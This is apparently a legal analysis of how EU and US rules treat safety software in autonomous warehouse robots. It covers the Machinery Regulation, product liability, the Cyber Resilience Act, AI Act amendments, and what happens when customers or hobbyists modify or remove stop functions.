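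Whether Nav2's monitor is a safety component is less clear. Giving software away can count as placing it on the market, but only if it is done in the course of a commercial activity. The Regulation probably doesn't cover a purely volunteer project, but it might cover a company that gives away a monitor to sell support for it. The Regulation's list of exemptions doesn't mention open-source software.

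### Which components need outside assessment?

A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU country has approved to assess products. Whether the company needs one depends on how its safety software works and how it sells that software.

| What performs the safety function | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary code inside the vehicle | The manufacturer |
| A person detector or safety logic unit on sale separately | The manufacturer if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, otherwise a notified body |
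| "Self-evolving" machine learning inside the vehicle | A notified body, for that system only |
| "Self-evolving" machine learning on sale separately | A notified body |

Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) show that the Commission had not yet cited any under the new Regulation in April 2026, so a supplier in the second row should check whether its standard has been cited since.

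The company's camera program could belong in the first or third row. The Regulation covers machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" but doesn't define that phrase. A model that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies. The company's model has fixed weights, so the company could argue that nothing evolves after the sale. An authority could answer that the model's behaviour still came from training rather than from hand-written rules.

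Official guidance may settle the question. The notified bodies' coordination group lists a sheet on these two machine-learning categories in its *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). The Commission's guide to the Regulation was due in the last quarter of 2026, but only draft chapters were available in October, according to IBF Solutions. Until the answer is clear, the company would be wise to ask a notified body before finishing the design.

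### Locked settings and a five-year log

Nav2 keeps stop zones in an unprotected text file, and the company can't deliver the vehicle that way. The Machinery Regulation requires a manufacturer to identify safety-critical software and data and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption. The manufacturer also has to prevent operators from changing settings where this could create a hazard. "Operator" includes people who install, adjust, maintain or repair the machine, so the rule covers a technician who shortens a stop zone.

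The vehicle must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, authorized or not. The log of these changes and of new safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. For self-evolving systems that perform safety functions in software, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on safety decisions, and each record must be kept for one year.

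Renaming a topic can bypass a safety program even when the program is unchanged, so a ROS developer should log the program's version, changes to the launch files and zone settings, and calls to any on/off service.

National authorities can request the source code or programming logic of the safety-related software if they need it to check the vehicle. If the company replaced Nav2's monitor with a closed product such as the 3Laws Supervisor, its contract should require the supplier to provide this material. The public has no such right, so an outside researcher could learn less about the new monitor than about the open-source one it replaced.

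These rules could conflict with GPLv3, which requires makers of consumer products to let owners install modified software. But the Machinery Regulation excludes most household appliances that come under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, and this probably includes robot vacuums. A conflict is more likely with a humanoid robot that a company sells to both factories and homes.

### When does the customer become the manufacturer?

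After the sale, the German warehouse may want to change the vehicle itself. It becomes the manufacturer only if it makes a "substantial modification", which must meet all of these conditions:

- The original manufacturer didn't foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its existing safety control system, or additional measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

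The table applies this definition to five changes. No court has tested these answers, because the Regulation doesn't apply yet.

| What the warehouse does | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Lengthens a stop zone within the limits in the manual | No, because the manufacturer planned for it |
| Adds a robot arm, and a second scanner that needs new logic in the safety controller | Yes |
| Adds a tall mast, and extra supports to stop the vehicle tipping over | Yes |
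| Raises the top speed to 2 m/s and lengthens the existing scanner's stop zone | Possibly not, because it adds no protective device |
| Deletes the stop function | Unclear |

The fourth change is more dangerous than the answer suggests, because it would increase the vehicle's braking distance from 1.1 m to 2 m. The last change shows that the definition fits additions better than removals. An authority could argue that a vehicle without a stop function needs a new protective device, and the warehouse could reply that it only needs the old one back. The definition would be better if it clearly covered the removal of a safety function.

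A warehouse that makes a substantial modification has to assess the changed vehicle and declare, "on its sole responsibility", that the vehicle meets the requirements. If the modification affects only one machine in a larger installation, these duties cover only that machine. Even after a smaller change, the warehouse must follow any rules its EU country sets to protect workers who use machinery, because it is their employer.

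Importers and distributors become manufacturers more easily, either by selling the vehicle under their own name or by changing it in a way that might affect its compliance. A dealer who deletes the stop function before delivery would therefore almost certainly take on the manufacturer's duties, though it is doubtful whether the warehouse would if it made the same change.

### Who pays for an injury?

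If the camera program fails to recognise a worker carrying a large box and the vehicle breaks the worker's leg, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets the worker claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The worker must still prove that the vehicle was defective and that the defect caused the injury. EU countries must write these rules into national law, and the rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

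The Directive treats software as a product whether it comes on a device or through the cloud, but "mere source code" counts as information. The recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, say that a software developer should count as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers create or supply it outside a commercial activity. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) adds that supplying software in exchange for personal data can be commercial. comma.ai would probably struggle to rely on this exemption for openpilot, since it sells the device that runs the software and receives driving data by default.

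Who pays depends on where the defect came from:

- **The company's own program:** The company is liable.
- **Code from a non-commercial Nav2 project:** The company is still liable, because it put the code into a commercial product. The volunteers are not.
- **A component from a commercial supplier:** The company and the supplier are both liable, and the worker can claim the full amount from either.
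- **A substantial modification by a reseller:** The reseller is liable as a manufacturer, except for defects in parts that the modification didn't affect.

A component supplier can avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the whole vehicle. A written safety manual would help. For example, if the manual stated the minimum braking rate for a stop zone, the supplier could more easily blame a company that copied the zone to a robot with weaker braking.

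The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its own updates cause, and for failing to supply safety updates while it controls the software. It can't defend itself by saying the vehicle was safe when it was sold.

Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, including technical records. They must presume a defect if the worker shows that the vehicle did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, though the company can try to disprove the defect. A missing stop function could therefore count against the company both with the machinery authorities and in court.

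If the warehouse had modified the vehicle only for its own use, it would probably not be liable under the Directive, because that rule covers modifiers who then supply the product to others or put it into service. The worker might instead have a claim under the national system for workplace accidents.

### Security duties for open-source parts

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers attacks and security holes rather than braking distances. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* explains that some provisions apply from September 2026 and the full Act from December 2027. For vehicles it sells in March 2027, the company therefore mainly has to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Vehicles it sells from 11 December 2027 must meet the full requirements, even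 if the model is older.

From then on, the company has to exercise "due diligence" when it uses third-party components, including free software. In a discussion of the draft Act, ds9a.nl's *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem* lists possible checks, such as whether the maker of a component has shown that it complies. If the company finds a vulnerability in its Nav2 fork, it has to tell the maintainers, fix the problem and share any fix it has written. Companies that keep private forks often have little reason to do this today.

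The Act matters for safety components because an attacker can disable one, for instance through an unprotected on/off service. The company would have to treat that as a security risk, whereas a stop zone that is 30 cm too short falls under the Machinery Regulation.

Organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use, which the Act calls open-source software stewards, have lighter duties. A steward must be a legal person, such as a foundation, so a volunteer who maintains a package alone isn't one. The Art of Service's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* lists a steward's main duties as a documented security policy, cooperation with authorities and a process for handling vulnerabilities. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking these rules.

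The Commission may also create voluntary programmes for checking open-source software, according to Springlex's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024). If such a programme covered Nav2, many robot makers could use the same security assessment. Each would still have to check its own settings and changes.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act defines a safety component more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The component doesn't have to be sold separately, and the product doesn't have to work without it. Obstacle avoidance inside a trained planner can therefore qualify. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency does not, unless its failure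 would endanger health and safety.

A safety component in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product law also requires an outside assessment. Whether the company's camera program meets that condition depends on how the disputed phrase "self-evolving behaviour" is read.

Even if the program is high-risk, most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly. The amendments leave AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission must add matching requirements to that regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes. Vehicles that the company sells in 2027 don't have to meet these requirements.

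The AI Act's own rules for modifiers matter more for software agents. The Act classes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity as high-risk. An integrator who adapts a general-purpose agent to shut down pumps when water pressure gets too high therefore takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the party responsible for a system. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists rebranding and substantial modification as other ways to take on these duties. Removing a guardrail would probably be a substantial modification if the system's compliance depended on it.

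The original provider then has to give the integrator technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. It can avoid this by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Commercial suppliers of parts must agree in writing on what help they will give, but people who publish tools or components under an open-source licence don't have to. That exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models.

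### Employers and courts in the United States

A company that sells the same vehicle in the United States doesn't need a CE mark or a federal equivalent. Federal law puts much of the responsibility on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA, which enforces the Act, has general rules on machine guards and industrial trucks but no standard specifically for robots. A warehouse that disables a stop function could break these rules even if the change would not count as substantial in Europe.

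Voluntary standards provide much of the technical detail. The R15.08 series for industrial mobile robots, for example, has separate parts for manufacturers and integrators. Customers can require these standards in contracts, and OSHA can use them as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard.

Injured workers usually can't sue their own employer, because workers' compensation replaces that right, so they often sue the manufacturer. The outcome depends on state law. Three cases from New York's highest court show how a removed safeguard can affect it:

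- In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic moulding machine. The court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for a design that had become unsafe only through this change.
- In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a forklift had a removable overhead guard. The court let the claim proceed because the manufacturer might have designed the truck for use without it.
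- In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), someone had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The court held that a manufacturer can still have a duty to warn about this danger, even if it isn't liable for the design.

The forklift case is the most awkward for modular safety. A robot maker that provides an off switch for its collision monitor may find it harder to argue that it never intended anyone to drive without the monitor. A documented docking mode with a low speed limit would be easier to defend than a general off switch.

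### Do these rules favour a separate component?

A company that sells complete robots in Europe could assess a vehicle itself if it left the stopping to a safety-rated laser scanner and controller and used its trained model only to plan routes. If it kept a learned person detector as a separate program, a notified body might have to assess only that program. If one large model both drove the vehicle and kept it from hitting people, the assessment would have to cover the whole model and would probably have to be repeated after retraining. A separate component also makes it easier to decide which files to lock and log, and which source code to give an authority.

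The incentive is weaker for a company that wants others to reuse its component. Selling an ordinary person detector separately can require an outside assessment that the same detector wouldn't need inside the company's own robot. Selling it separately also makes the company liable for injuries involving machines that other people built. Some companies may therefore keep a good safety component to themselves. Non-commercial open-source projects avoid most of these duties, but the robot maker then has to produce the evidence that a commercial supplier would have provided.

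### A robot modified at home

A hobbyist who buys a robot and deletes its stop function at home has few duties under these laws. The Machinery Regulation exempts non-professional users who substantially modify their own machine for their own use. The Product Liability Directive doesn't make the hobbyist liable as a manufacturer either, because the change isn't part of a commercial activity. If the robot injures a visitor, the visitor can still sue the hobbyist under ordinary national law, but will usually have to prove negligence.

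The exemption in the Machinery Regulation covers modifying a machine but not building one. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a person who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use. Under a literal reading, a hobbyist who builds a robot from parts could have more duties than one who removes the safeguards from a robot they bought.

Publishing the change could put many more people at risk. If the hobbyist shares the modified code free of charge and outside any business, the Directive doesn't apply to that code. A thousand other owners could install it on their own robots, and each would have the same exemption under the Machinery Regulation. The original manufacturer could argue that its robots were safe until their owners changed them, so an injured visitor might have nobody to sue except an uninsured owner.
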